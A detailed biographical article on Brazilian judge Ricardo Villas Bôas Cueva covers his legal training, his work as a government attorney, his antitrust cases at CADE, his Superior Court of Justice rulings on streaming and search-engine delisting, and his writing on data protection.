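# Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva: from government attorney and antitrust commissioner to Brazil's Superior Court of Justice and the Senate's AI commission

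## Legal education and work as a state and federal attorney

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva (born 28 May 1962 in São Paulo) is a Brazilian judge. He joined the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) in June 2011. In 2022 he chaired the temporary commission of outside jurists that drafted the Senate's text on regulating artificial intelligence, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. Before becoming a judge, Cueva was an attorney for the State of São Paulo and for the federal treasury, and a commissioner of Brazil's antitrust authority.

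Brazil had no general AI statute in 2022, so the people drafting one had to build it from older areas of law that already dealt with large companies, personal data or harm to consumers. Cueva had worked in several of these areas. His earlier posts are therefore good evidence of the expertise he had when the Senate picked him, but much weaker evidence of why it picked him or of what ended up in the text, since a chair does not write a commission's draft alone.

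### The PGFN, CADE and the STJ

The Procuradoria-Geral da Fazenda Nacional (PGFN) is the federal government's tax law office. Its attorneys, the Procuradores da Fazenda Nacional, advise on tax matters, and they collect and defend federal tax claims in court.

CADE, the Conselho Administrativo de Defesa Econômica, is Brazil's antitrust authority and rules on mergers and anticompetitive conduct such as price-fixing. According to *CAE do Senado aprova indicados ao Cade*, a Congresso em Foco news report on a later group of nominees, the agency is responsible for preventing offences against the economic order and can also judge them in its own tribunal. Its commissioners therefore decide cases much as judges do, although CADE belongs to the executive branch.

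The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) is the highest court for interpreting federal law other than the Constitution, which a separate supreme court interprets. If courts in two states read the same article of the Civil Code differently, the STJ settles how to interpret it. Its judges have the title of minister. The government first filled all 33 seats in June 1989, according to the court's book on its first 25 years. The court handles about 700,000 cases a year, or some 21,000 per seat, according to an interview in Correio Braziliense (2025). Many of these cases involve consumer, banking and health law.

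### Degrees in São Paulo, Harvard and Frankfurt

Cueva took a law degree at the University of São Paulo, a master's in tax law at Harvard Law School and a doctorate in environmental tax law at Goethe University Frankfurt. The press office of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) listed these degrees, without years, in a May 2011 biography included in *Cerimônia de Posse do Exmo. Dr. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva* (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, 2011), a file on his swearing-in. The day after the ceremony, the presiding judge of the Third Panel, one of the STJ's two private-law panels, read out the same list in nearly the same words in *Profere palavras de boas-vindas ao Ministro Villas Bôas Cuevas na 3ª Turma* (Uyeda, 2011). Uyeda seems to have used the press office's text, so the speech probably doesn't independently confirm the degrees.

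The press office did not name the thesis either, but it was almost certainly published as Cueva's German-language book on charges for the use of water in Germany and Brazil. The book's language, subject and scholarly format, with about 150 pages of text and more than 30 pages of bibliography, all fit the Frankfurt doctorate.

The first chapter of Cueva's book covers the economics of external effects. For example, a factory that discharges waste into a river saves the cost of cleaning it, while somebody downstream bears the damage. The chapter goes through the standard responses: doing nothing, taxing the harm, setting a target and a price to reach it, issuing licences that firms can trade, and paying subsidies. DRZE's *Economic Incentives*, a short entry from a German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, lists much the same responses, starting with taxes on damaging behaviour.

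A tax cleans a river by shifting relative prices, as Gawel describes in *Alte und neue Rahmenbedingungen für Wassernutzungsabgaben*. The state takes purchasing power from whoever uses the water, which makes using it more expensive compared with the alternatives. Suppose two factories each discharge 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Factory A can remove it for R$20 a tonne, while Factory B, with older equipment, would have to spend R$80. The state charges both the same amount per tonne discharged, and each factory either pays the charge or removes the pollutant, whichever costs less.

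| Charge per tonne | Who cleans | Tonnes still discharged | Spent on cleaning | Revenue for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R$10 | Neither | 200 | R$0 | R$2,000 |
| R$50 | A | 100 | R$2,000 | R$5,000 |
| R$90 | A and B | 0 | R$10,000 | R$0 |

At R$50 the discharge halves, and the factory that can clean more cheaply does all the cleaning. If the state had instead ordered each factory to remove 50 tonnes, the river would have been just as clean, but cleaning would have cost R$5,000 (R$1,000 for A and R$4,000 for B) rather than R$2,000. This is the main argument for using a price instead of a uniform order. The state also doesn't need to know what cleaning costs in each factory to use a price.

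The authority does need to know where to set the rate. The British economist Arthur Pigou's approach is to charge exactly the damage that a tonne does. If that damage is R$50, the charge should be R$50, and making B clean as well would mean spending R$80 to prevent R$50 of harm. But damage is hard to measure. Under the alternative, which economists call the standard-price approach, the authority picks a tolerable total, say 100 tonnes, and adjusts the charge until discharges fall to that level. In this example, any rate between R$20 and R$80 would work. Tradable licences achieve the same result by fixing the total directly. The state gives each factory licences for 50 tonnes, and A, which can clean cheaply, sells its share to B.

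For a lawyer, the last column of the table matters as much as the third. Gawel stresses that such charges both steer behaviour and raise money. These purposes can conflict, because a charge that completely deters the behaviour raises no money. A finance ministry may well prefer a charge that fails to deter it.

Most of Cueva's book concerns the law surrounding this mechanism. German law distinguishes a tax, which goes into the general budget and gives the payer no specific benefit in return, from a fee, which is charged for an individual benefit. It also recognises contributions and special levies, each with its own conditions. The classification can decide whether a charge is valid, because the German states have very little power to create new taxes. Cueva worked through these categories and the objections that a payer might raise from fundamental rights (property, occupational freedom,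 equal treatment) and from European law. He then turned to specific charges, including Baden-Württemberg's "water penny" (a levy on taking water from rivers and the ground), a similar levy on groundwater in Hesse, and the charge under the federal act on waste water. He discussed the withdrawal levies under fees for the use of a resource, which is a way of keeping them out of the category of taxes.

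The last part of the book, nearly half of its text, examines the same problem in Brazil. It has one chapter each on the legal framework, the water management system of the State of São Paulo and the national system. The chapters on the two systems each include a section of criticism, and the book ends with a comparative summary.

Whether such charges change behaviour at the rates governments actually set is a separate empirical question that researchers were still studying years later. In a doctoral thesis at Cologne, *Die steuerlichen Lenkungsnormen im Bereich Umwelt*, Arruda Matheos de Lima (2014) set out to examine whether environmental tax rules can achieve what legislators want from them. Hartmann (2017) reviewed two decades of Brazilian water charges with a similar concern in *20 Jahre Wassernutzungsabgaben in Brasilien*.

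Readers interested in the AI commission may find Cueva's method more interesting than his subject, water. He took a regulatory instrument from abroad, asked what it was for, checked it against constitutional limits and then compared it with what Brazil had. Drafting a law on a new technology with foreign models to consider requires something similar, though this doesn't show that his work on water led to his work on AI.

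The only first-hand account of Cueva as a researcher in these years comes from Juarez Tavares, a senior federal prosecutor who knew him at the University of Frankfurt. Cueva was writing his doctorate there while Tavares held a postdoctoral position and taught as a visiting professor. Tavares spoke at the Third Panel's session of 14 June 2011, Cueva's first. In the minutes that Uyeda reproduces, he called Cueva an investigator of the law and said that the doctoral thesis and his whole time in Germany had shown it. He praised Cueva's legal sensibility and his refusal to be swayed by prejudice or by conclusions that others had already reached. Tavares also said that he had known in Frankfurt of Cueva's master's from Harvard, which places that degree before the doctorate.

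Tavares was giving a welcome speech, an occasion that calls for praise, and every judge who spoke that day was complimentary. Tavares gave no example of a question that Cueva had handled well and did not describe what was in the thesis. His remarks help confirm that the two men overlapped in Frankfurt and that Cueva did serious research there, but they are weak evidence of Cueva's quality as a scholar.

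### Attorney for São Paulo and for the National Treasury

The official biography gives the least detail on Cueva's two attorney posts. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça listed him as a former attorney of the State of São Paulo and of the National Treasury, without giving dates, units, senior positions or cases. The order of the list suggests that the state post came first, but the biography does not state this. It is also unclear how the two jobs fitted around his years at Harvard and Frankfurt.

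Under the 1988 Constitution, candidates become state attorneys or National Treasury attorneys through a public competition that combines examinations with points for degrees and other qualifications, so a governor or president cannot appoint someone to the entry grade at will. The posts are also permanent. A CV on Gov.br, the federal government's portal, lists another National Treasury attorney as a tenured civil servant of the Finance Ministry. Tenure lets these attorneys give a minister unwelcome advice without losing their jobs.

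A state attorney represents the state in court and advises its departments. Until 2006, the state of São Paulo had no public defender's office, so its attorneys also provided legal aid to people who could not pay for a lawyer. An attorney there might have defended the state against a claim for damages, reviewed a public contract or represented a tenant. There is no record of which of these Cueva did.

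The federal post was closer to his academic field. Its main work is collecting unpaid tax. In outline, the revenue service assesses a tax, and if the taxpayer neither pays nor wins an administrative appeal, the file goes to the PGFN. An attorney there must check that the debt is lawful before entering it in the register of debts owed to the federal government. The entry produces a certificate that the courts presume to be correct, which allows the attorney to begin enforcement without first winning a lawsuit. Under Law 6.830 of 1980, the debtor then has five days from the summons to pay or put up security. If he does neither, the court can seize assets. A debtor who wants to contest the claim must generally provide the security first and then has thirty days to file a defence.

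These are strong powers, and the attorney's check at registration is one of the main safeguards against their misuse. In the rest of the work, the PGFN defends the government against companies that sue to have a tax annulled or refunded. Anyone who does this for some years learns how businesses respond to a badly drafted rule and how much one word in a statute can matter. It seems reasonable to suppose that Cueva learned this too, but without a documented case from his time there, this is only a supposition.

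Villas Bôas Cueva was not the only PGFN attorney to move into antitrust. CADE's notice on Gov.br about a later round of commissioners includes José Levi, a National Treasury attorney since 2000. Congresso em Foco counted two nominees from the PGFN in that round, but CADE's notice describes the second, Diogo Thomson, as a federal attorney who had worked at CADE since 2007.

### Business law at IBMEC

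From 2002 to 2004 Cueva taught business law in São Paulo at IBMEC, a private business school founded as an institute for studying capital markets. The official biography gives no dates for the rest of his early career. The press office did not state whether he was still a treasury attorney while he taught there.

Brazil's present Civil Code took effect in January 2003, midway through his time there. It took over the general rules on businesses and most types of company from the Commercial Code of 1850, so anyone teaching the subject in those years had to rework the course. Cueva's degrees and public posts had mostly concerned what private parties owe the state. Teaching probably also gave him regular work on what they owe one another under company law and commercial contracts, and on the liability of partners and managers. He would need both kinds of law in his next post, as a commissioner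 of CADE. The Senate approved his nomination on 7 July 2004, according to Senado Federal's *Votações Nominais*.

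## Commissioner of the antitrust authority CADE

Cueva took office at CADE on 28 July 2004, three weeks after the Senate vote, and left on 8 August 2008. *Histórico de autoridades do Cade*, Campos's list of the authority's members since 1963, gives both dates. Under Law 8.884 of 1994, the antitrust statute of the time, the president of Brazil appointed commissioners after Senate approval, so Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva formally appointed Cueva. It is unclear who suggested Cueva to him. A term lasted two years and the government could renew it once, so Cueva's four years imply a reappointment in 2006.

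The council had a president and six commissioners. Elizabeth Farina, an economist from the University of São Paulo, became president on the day Cueva joined and led the council for almost his whole time there. Her *Quatro anos à frente do CADE* is the fullest account of the council's work in those years. Because she was assessing her own presidency, her figures are more useful than her judgments.

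### How the council decided cases

Two secretariats, SEAE in the Finance Ministry and SDE in the Justice Ministry, gathered the evidence and wrote opinions, and CADE then judged the cases. According to *As joint ventures e a defesa da livre concorrência* (Fraga, 2010), an undergraduate law thesis on one CADE case, companies had to notify a merger if one of them had a turnover above R$400 million or if the deal produced a market share of 20% or more.

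CADE normally drew lots to choose a rapporteur for each new case. The rapporteur studied the file and voted first, and the other commissioners followed. Any of them could postpone the vote to a later session by asking to study the file. If the rapporteur lost, the first commissioner to disagree wrote the ruling.

The main weakness of merger review was that companies could complete a deal and report it up to fifteen working days later. By the time the council voted, the buyer might have closed plants, moved staff and learned the other company's prices. CADE could still order the companies to separate, but that is much harder than stopping them from combining. In 2005 the council was still ruling on a series of purchases of iron-ore producers that the mining company Vale had begun in 2000. CADE could sign agreements with companies to keep a deal reversible, though Farina warned that slow analysis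 put even these agreements at risk. In 2005 the government sent Congress a bill that would have required approval before completion, but Congress had not passed it when Cueva left.

According to Farina, CADE reviewed about 500 mergers a year, 30% of the number notified to the US Federal Trade Commission, although the US economy was fifteen times the size of Brazil's. It imposed restrictions in only about 8% of cases. Even the simplest merger had to go through both secretariats, a rapporteur and the full council, because the law gave CADE no way to close it earlier. Some mergers had little to do with Brazil, such as that of the American retailers Kmart and Sears, which was on the agenda for 23 February 2005. During Farina's presidency, the council narrowed the turnover test to count only sales in Brazil.

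It also sent simple mergers through a faster procedure, which covered about 75% of them between 2005 and 2008. Rapporteurs circulated their votes in advance, any commissioner could pull a case out for discussion, and the council approved the rest as a block. This cut the session time for these cases from two hours to ten minutes. The council took the idea from STJ panels. The average time a merger spent at CADE fell from 85 to 47 days.

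### Cueva's caseload

CADE's *Pauta 341ª Sessão Ordinária* (2005), the agenda for a council session, lists 40 items. Cueva was rapporteur in ten of them, including six mergers, and was holding three more for study. His mergers ranged from consumer credit (HSBC's purchase of Losango) to industrial software (Honeywell and Aspen). The agenda also included a fuel distributor's challenge to a penalty notice, for which CADE had drawn his name five weeks earlier, on 19 January 2005.

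In December 2005 CADE reassigned 44 cases, after two commissioners' terms had ended that autumn. Cueva received seven, according to CADE's *Ata de Distribuição Ordinária nº 382* (2005). One was a request to reopen, on new facts, a case against Microsoft's Brazilian subsidiary and the software reseller TBA. Another was between the telephone company Telemar and a directory publisher. These cases are the closest to his later work on technology, but they are among dozens of others about buses, sugar, lifts and chemicals. Since CADE assigned most cases by lot, the list is little evidence of his interests or of what his colleagues thought he was good at.

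He was still busy in his last months at CADE. In March 2008 he received ten of the 46 cases listed in CADE's *Ata da 489ª Sessão Ordinária de Distribuição* (2008). CADE's *Pauta 425ª Sessão Ordinária* (2008) lists him as rapporteur in mergers involving supermarkets and nickel in July, a month before he left.

### The tractor merger

One of Cueva's larger cases in early 2005 was the American company AGCO's purchase of the tractor maker Valtra from the Finnish group Kone. AGCO already sold Massey Ferguson tractors in Brazil. Cueva was also rapporteur for a request by CNH, a rival, for an interim measure against the deal. Both the merger review and the request were still open in April, according to CADE's *Pauta 344ª Sessão Ordinária* (2005).

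If a merger lets the combined company raise its prices, rivals usually gain, because they can raise theirs too. They lose if it leads the company to offer lower prices or better products, so a competitor may complain about a merger that would help farmers. But a rival may also fear that the new company will shut it out of dealers or parts, and then its interests may match those of farmers. The rapporteur had to work out which was more likely.

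AGCO and Valtra were the two largest companies in the Brazilian market for farm tractors, according to Silva and Vian, who later measured the merger's effect in a study for the *Revista de Economia e Sociologia Rural*. They used the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price:

L = (P − MC) / P

A company that sells a tractor for R$100,000 and spends R$80,000 to make one more has an index of 0.2. Silva and Vian found that the merger did not significantly change how strongly buyers reacted to prices, but that market power was already high and rose significantly afterwards.

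Both findings can be true under a standard model of competition, the Cournot model, in which companies compete by choosing how much to produce. In this model, the average index in a market is the sum of the squared market shares divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales when prices rise by 1%). Suppose four companies have shares of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and the elasticity is 2. The squared shares add up to 0.255, so the average index is about 0.13. If the first two companies merge and keep their combined share of 55%, the sum rises to 0.405 and the index to about 0.20. The index rises because fewer companies compete, even though buyers are as sensitive to price as before.

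The council had to predict the merger's effect and could not use these results, which Silva and Vian obtained afterward. A higher index also does not prove that farmers paid more, since margins rise when costs fall. Still, the study suggests that the concern in Cueva's file was real. AGCO kept Valtra, so the council did not ultimately undo the purchase. The agendas do not record Cueva's vote or any conditions the council attached.

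### The paper merger

CADE reassigned the Ripasa case to Cueva in December 2005, but Fraga reports that Luiz Fernando Schuartz was the rapporteur who brought it to a vote. The case still shows the kind of judgement that the council had to make.

Suzano and Votorantim, two of Brazil's three largest paper companies, agreed on 10 November 2004 to buy Ripasa from the three families that controlled it. Each would own half. They notified the deal on 2 December, the last day of the fifteen-day notification period. They planned to turn Ripasa into a shared factory, with each company taking half of the output and selling it in competition with the other.

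Companies that share a factory may stop competing with each other. The owners' contract therefore banned them from exchanging commercial information, and an independent manager was to run the factory and meet each owner separately about budgets and plans. Companies with market power usually raise prices by producing less, but the contract required the factory to run at or above full capacity. Still, no contract could stop each owner from knowing roughly what the other's paper from that factory had cost to make. Each also had to approve the factory's annual budget, so either could block it.

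The council first accepted SEAE's market definition, which separated pulp from four kinds of paper, including the cut sheets used in printers. The markets were national except for coated paper, where large foreign producers competed. The companies' combined share was above 20% in the affected markets.

Schuartz then asked what would stop the companies from raising prices. Under the secretariats' guidelines, imports, new competitors or strong existing rivals could each be enough. According to Fraga's summary of his vote, imports would be enough only for coated paper, and even those would not arrive quickly. Neither new competitors nor existing rivals would be enough in any of the five markets.

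Schuartz voted to undo the deal but lost by three votes to two, with two of the seven members unable to take part. Abraham Sicsú, who had been the first to disagree with him, wrote the ruling, which approved the purchase with restrictions. Undoing the deal would have been a cleaner remedy but would have eliminated any savings from shared production, while the restrictions would need monitoring for years. It was also late to undo the deal, because Ripasa had left the stock exchange in June 2006, while the case was still open.

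It is unclear why Cueva gave up the case or whether he voted, so the ruling is not evidence of how he weighed savings against competition.

### The medicines case

Cueva was rapporteur in a case against twenty drug makers, including Abbott, Bayer, Roche and Eurofarma, over alleged joint action against generic medicines. The pharmacy council of the Federal District had filed the complaint in 1999, the year Brazil passed its law on generics. *Mercado de fabricação de medicamentos para uso humano* (Bastos, 2025), a CADE study of the industry, also lists the trade association Abifarma among the accused.

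A generic has the same active ingredient, dose and form as the original, and a pharmacist can safely substitute it. Generics thus threaten every established brand, but one drug maker can do little about them alone. If it refuses to deal with wholesalers that carry generics, they can turn to its competitors. The refusal becomes dangerous when most large suppliers join in. An authority therefore has to show that the companies agreed on what to do, and did not merely react in the same way to the same threat. Generics did eventually establish themselves, and by 2023 they made up 43% of the packages of medicine sold in Brazil, according to figures that Bastos cites.

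The case was on the council's agenda in February 2005. By 6 April another commissioner, Luiz Fernando Rigato Vasconcellos, had taken the file to study it. Since the rapporteur votes first, Cueva had probably presented his conclusions by then, but the agendas don't include his vote or the council's decision.

Seven of the ten files he received in March 2008 also concerned drug makers, and six of those had come from a parliamentary inquiry into medicines. The six have file numbers from 2000, and the seventh has one from 1997. After eight or more years, witnesses forget, documents disappear, and a fine deters less.

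### Cartels, fines and criticism

Unlike a merger review, a cartel investigation deals with past harm that the companies have tried to hide. During Cueva's term, Brazil began to use stronger methods. According to Farina, the first cartel conviction based on telephone taps came in 2005 and the first based on seized documents in 2006. Fines rose from 1% of turnover in the cartel cases of 1999 to 20% between 2004 and 2008.

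A 2007 law also let CADE settle with companies accused of running a cartel. Business groups wanted settlements without an admission of guilt. Farina thought a settlement served the public only if the company confessed and helped find evidence, because otherwise it saved investigators little work. CADE eventually required a confession in cases that relied on information from a leniency agreement, in which one member of a cartel reports the others in return for lighter treatment.

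Enforcement remained the council's weak point. Companies paid only slightly more than 20% of the fines without a court case. Judges often suspended CADE's decisions, partly because earlier governments had used price controls and failed stabilisation plans against companies. One judge told Farina he had stopped a case because he believed the government only ever wanted to control inflation. Farina was more hopeful about the higher courts, where she saw case law forming in favour of antitrust enforcement. She also thought better-trained staff had made CADE's decisions more likely to be upheld. Until June 2004 the authority had relied on a few political appointees and on contractors who could not work on cases. Career officials arrived only in August 2006.

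*A práxis antitruste no Brasil*, a study of 330 votes from 1994 to 2004, also criticised the council for generally applying antitrust theory weakly. The council often failed, for example, to test whether buyers would switch to another product, which is the basis for defining a market. Cueva served for only the last five months of that period, so the study provides little evidence about his own votes. The documented record contains no comparable study of his votes and no court ruling overturning any of them.

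CADE's ruling (2005) confirms one of Cueva's votes. On 14 September 2005, he and five colleagues unanimously approved Cargill's sale of orange-juice assets to Cutrale and Fischer without restrictions. Luiz Carlos Delorme Prado was the rapporteur, so the reasoning was Prado's. The record as a whole shows much more about what Cueva had to do at CADE than about what he thought. He spent four years estimating harm that might never happen, often with little evidence, and deciding whether the best response was a prohibition, a condition or no action.

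Farina's term ended on 27 July 2008, and Cueva became interim president for twelve days, until his own term ended. Campos gives 2004 as the start of his interim presidency, which must be a mistake for 28 July 2008.

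## Judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça and author on compliance and data protection

Few records show what Cueva did in the almost three years between leaving CADE and joining the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ). The press biographies in the STJ's file on his appointment describe him as a lawyer but list no position after CADE. According to the minutes that Uyeda reproduces, Cueva told his colleagues at his first session that he had admired them and followed their rulings as a lawyer. He therefore probably practised law in those years, but it is unclear for whom.

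### How a lawyer joins the court

The Constitution reserves a third of the STJ's seats for judges from the federal regional courts and a third for judges from the state appeal courts. Lawyers and prosecutors share the rest. To qualify, a lawyer needs more than ten years of practice, notable legal knowledge and a clean reputation. The bar association sends the court six names, the court's judges shortlist three by vote, and the president of Brazil picks one. The Senate must then approve the choice by an absolute majority, 41 of 81 senators.

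The court can also refuse to shortlist any of the bar's candidates, as it did in February 2008, when none of the six lawyers on the list for one seat won enough votes. That seat had been empty since September 2007, and two more lawyers' seats fell vacant before the deadlock ended, the last when Nilson Naves retired in April 2010. Dilma Rousseff, who became president in January 2011, filled all three seats at once with her first appointments to the court, choosing Cueva for Naves's seat.

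A lawyers' seat can go to someone who has never worked in private practice, because government attorneys and company lawyers also belong to the bar. Antônio Carlos Ferreira, one of the other two nominees, had been a staff lawyer at the state-owned bank Caixa for more than 25 years. Cueva's time as a state and federal attorney probably also counted towards his ten years.

The Senate's constitution and justice committee handled Cueva's nomination in two stages. On 4 May 2011, Senator Francisco Dornelles was rapporteur, and committee members automatically received time to study the nomination (Senado Federal, *13ª Reunião Ordinária da Comissão de Constituição, Justiça e Cidadania*, 2011). At a June session on other nominees, the committee's chairman explained that nominees need not attend the first stage, and that in the second, senators question them and then vote in secret (Senado Federal,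 *Ata da 33ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Constituição, Justiça e Cidadania*, 2011).

Cueva's hearing took place on the morning of 10 May, and the full Senate approved all three nominees that afternoon. Rousseff signed the decree appointing him on 19 May, and he took office on 13 June. The decree does not give her reasons for choosing him over the other two lawyers on the shortlist.

### The Senate hearing

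Senators asked Cueva about a constitutional amendment proposed by Cezar Peluso, then president of the Supreme Court. When an appeal has suspensive effect, the winner in the lower court has to wait for the result before collecting. Peluso wanted to end this effect for appeals to the higher courts, including the STJ, so that losers would gain less by appealing merely to delay.

Cueva said the proposal was meant to stop lawsuits from dragging on, and he saw merit in it. But he thought a new Code of Civil Procedure, then before Congress, would tend to solve the problem anyway. He also agreed with some of the bar's objections. In criminal cases, and in civil cases where enforcement immediately gives the winner everything, a victory on appeal might come too late to repair the damage, as when a man is acquitted after serving his sentence. Cueva said the question was not trivial and Congress should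 weigh both views. His answer was cautious and convenient for a nominee who needed senators' votes and was speaking in front of representatives of the bar and three STJ judges.

Cueva was more direct about judicial activism, in which courts go beyond applying the law and start to shape public policy. He accepted that judges can be creative within the range of possible interpretations, but warned that courts could usurp Parliament's power when they create or endorse policies contrary to those of the legislature and the executive. He said a ruling that grants a benefit to some people at the expense of others can subvert the logic of the policy, the budget, and the relation between a measure's cost and its social benefits.

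He gave no example, but lawsuits for expensive medicines fit his description. Suppose a health department has R$10 million and can treat 10,000 patients at R$1,000 each. Five other patients sue, and in each case a judge who sees only one sick person and one drug orders the department to buy that drug for R$1 million. Half the budget goes to these five people, and 5,000 others lose their treatment.

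At the same hearing, Ferreira disagreed. He thought activism was compatible with the separation of powers if judges used it prudently, considered what the state could afford, and above all protected the minimum a person needs to live. The five patients may have no other way to enforce their constitutional right to health. The two nominees disagreed mainly about whether judges can be trusted to limit the danger of activism.

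Cueva's argument was partly economic, unsurprisingly for a former CADE commissioner. It was also about who should decide, a question he returned to several times as a judge and author.

### The Third Panel

The Third and Fourth Panels, the court's two private-law panels, each have five judges and hear disputes over contracts, consumer rights, banks, companies, insolvency, families and health insurance. They sit together as the Second Section, which settles differences between their rulings. Most cases arrive as special appeals, which concern only questions of federal law, so the court does not re-examine the facts.

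Cueva chose the Third Panel himself, according to Uyeda. Nancy Andrighi, one of its members, said that her colleagues had more than a hundred years of combined experience as judges and that he would bring a different way of looking at cases. Cueva replied that he hoped to learn from them and to take part in creating law at the highest level. A month earlier, he had warned senators about activism but had also told them that interpretation could be creative within limits.

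He was still on the Third Panel in 2018. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça's *Ministros em atividade* (2024) lists him among the sitting judges in August of that year. Brazilian judges must retire at 75, so he could stay on the court until May 2037.

### Streaming and search engines

In February 2017 Cueva was rapporteur in a case about online radio (REsp 1.559.264). ECAD, which collects royalties for the public performance of music in Brazil, wanted payment for it from a company in the telephone group Oi. The court had to decide whether a performance is public if each listener hears it alone, on a computer or phone. Cueva concluded that it is, because anyone who visited the site could hear the music, however few people were listening at a given moment. He also treated the simultaneous retransmission of a radio programme online as a separate use, for which ECAD could charge again. The Second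 Section agreed with him.

The copyright statute dates from 1998, before music streaming was common, but it covers transmission by any means, so Cueva could apply it to streaming without going against its text. In the case on search results the panel decided a year later, he thought the text supported the opposite conclusion.

News sites had linked a woman to suspected fraud in a competition she entered to become a judge in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Investigators closed the case for lack of evidence, and she later became a public prosecutor. More than a decade after the events, the first result of a search for her name was still a report on the suspected fraud. She had sued Google, Yahoo and Microsoft in 2009 to stop them from showing the articles to people who searched for her name, but she did not ask for the articles to be deleted.

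The first judge rejected her claim. The state appeal court reversed that decision and ordered each company to install a filter separating her name from the news about the fraud, with a fine of R$3,000 for each day of delay. Google and Yahoo appealed to the STJ.

The ruling, published as the Superior Tribunal de Justiça's *Recurso Especial nº 1.660.168*, includes all the judges' opinions. Andrighi, the rapporteur, voted for the companies in August 2017. Marco Aurélio Bellizze voted in November to keep the order but cut the fine to R$1,000, and Moura Ribeiro joined him on 6 March 2018. Cueva then asked for time to study the file, and on 20 March he sided with Andrighi, tying the vote. Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino broke the tie in the woman's favour on 8 May, leaving Cueva in the minority of a three-to-two decision.

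Cueva accepted that her wish might be legitimate but objected mainly to the form of the order. Brazil's internet statute of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, allows a court to hold a company liable for other people's content if the company ignores a specific order to remove it. Under Article 19, such an order is void unless it identifies the content clearly enough for the company to locate it. The STJ had consistently read this as requiring the order to give the page's web address.

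An order that lists web addresses requires Google to remove those pages from its results. Filtering is a much larger task, since the company has to find every page about the fraud, including future ones, and decide whether each is about this woman or someone with the same name. Cueva held that the appeal court had in effect refused to apply Article 19. Under Supreme Court precedent, a court may do that only if it declares the provision unconstitutional.

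He also found the order inconsistent with a case the panel had decided a week earlier, in which someone had stolen a memory card from a 16-year-old girl and published an intimate video from it. The judges had unanimously refused to make Google screen its results in advance. They required it to remove only the pages whose addresses it received. Cueva thought it made no sense to refuse a filter against plainly illegal material and then impose one against journalism that appeared to be lawful.

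Andrighi and Bellizze had both discussed the best-known foreign precedent, a 2014 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had asked Google to stop showing newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property for a debt. The court held that a search engine processes personal data and may have to remove such links even if the original publication was lawful. Cueva pointed out that the judgment concerned specific links and did not require a filter. Brazil also had its own statute on the subject.

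Bellizze wrote in reply that he had cited the European judgment only to show that the companies could technically do what the woman asked. Microsoft had argued that no machine could tell her from people with the same name or judge what an article was about. The STJ had written in 2012 that artificial intelligence was not advanced enough to recognise illegal or offensive content. Cueva did not rely on this claim, and his argument from Article 19 does not weaken as the technology improves.

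On the merits, Bellizze argued that Brazilian law, including the Marco Civil, also protects privacy, and that a judge must weigh rules of equal rank against each other. In his view, breaking the link between a name and an old story did little harm to the public, because anyone interested in the fraud could still search for it.

Cueva's weakest argument was that the remedy would not fully work, because the articles would stay online and other search engines would still find them. But most people who look up a prosecutor use one of a few search engines, and Andrighi herself wrote that the three companies had a virtual monopoly. Hiding the story from most casual searchers probably mattered a lot to the woman. His point about Article 19 was much stronger, though under it she would have to search for new copies of the story and report each address herself.

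Later rulings partly supported his position. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not allow a general right to block true and lawfully obtained facts merely because time has passed. The Third Panel reviewed the prosecutor's case in 2022 in light of that ruling and kept its order, because delisting does not remove an article.

### His writing on privacy

Cueva had written about the same question before he voted, in *Evolução do direito ao esquecimento no Judiciário* (Cueva, 2018), a chapter in a book on civil law. The chapter distinguishes two meanings of the "right to be forgotten": the erasure of personal data from the internet, and a ban on media coverage of old events that no longer matter to the public but still hurt someone. The publisher closed the edition on 10 November 2017, three days after Bellizze voted in the search case and four months before Cueva did. The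 chapter's summary of the Costeja case reappears almost word for word in Cueva's vote, which is unusually direct evidence that he drew on his scholarship as a judge.

To illustrate the second meaning, he compared two cases that the STJ's Fourth Panel had decided in 2013. A man whom a court had acquitted of taking part in the 1993 Candelária massacre in Rio won R$50,000 because a television programme named him as a participant years later. The brothers of Aída Curi, who was murdered in 1958, sued over a programme about her death and lost, because the judges considered the crime part of history and gave priority to press freedom.

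The chapter also covers a June 2017 Supreme Court hearing on the Curi case. A lawyer for newspaper and magazine publishers called the right to be forgotten the opposite of history. Google's representative thought it unnecessary because judges could already weigh privacy against information. Anderson Schreiber, speaking for a civil law institute, defended a narrower version of the right. He argued that people should not have to live with past facts that no longer reflect who they are, and that courts should consider a person's objective situation, not what they would like to hide.

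Cueva agreed more with the critics. He thought the public interest should almost always prevail over privacy, and that a ban on media coverage would rest on vague criteria such as whether news is still relevant. But he distinguished the public interest from mere public curiosity, two things a broadcaster may have commercial reasons to confuse.

Cueva compared the European and Brazilian systems for erasing information from the internet. After the Costeja judgment, Google set up a form for removal requests. In three years, Google assessed 720,000 requests and removed 43% of more than two million links. Cueva argued that courts almost always weigh conflicting rights better than a private company, which has good reason to fear acting as a censor. He therefore preferred Article 19, which requires a court order.

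The obvious objection is that a lawsuit can take years, while filling in a form takes a few minutes. The prosecutor's lawsuit had taken almost nine years by the 2018 ruling. Cueva mentioned that small claims courts could hear such cases, which would help, but many people would still put up with an embarrassing search result instead of suing. The removal rate of 43% does not show how many of Google's decisions were right. The Supreme Court has since moved away from his position. In June 2025 it held Article 19 partly unconstitutional and required platforms to act on many kinds of illegal content without a court order, but for offences against a person's honour, it kept the rule that platforms are liable only if they have received one.

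Though sceptical of the right to be forgotten, Cueva supported data protection in general. *A insuficiente proteção de dados pessoais no Brasil* (Cueva, 2017), an article in a civil law journal, begins with the falling cost of computing and storage. Governments and companies, he wrote, routinely build profiles to classify people and discriminate between them by habits, biological traits, preferences and beliefs. He considered this a threat to human dignity as well as to privacy. Many countries had responded by recognising a right to "informational self-determination", which lets individuals decide who may see and use their data. Brazil had scattered rules on privacy and consumer databases but no general statute, and Cueva thought it essential to pass one.

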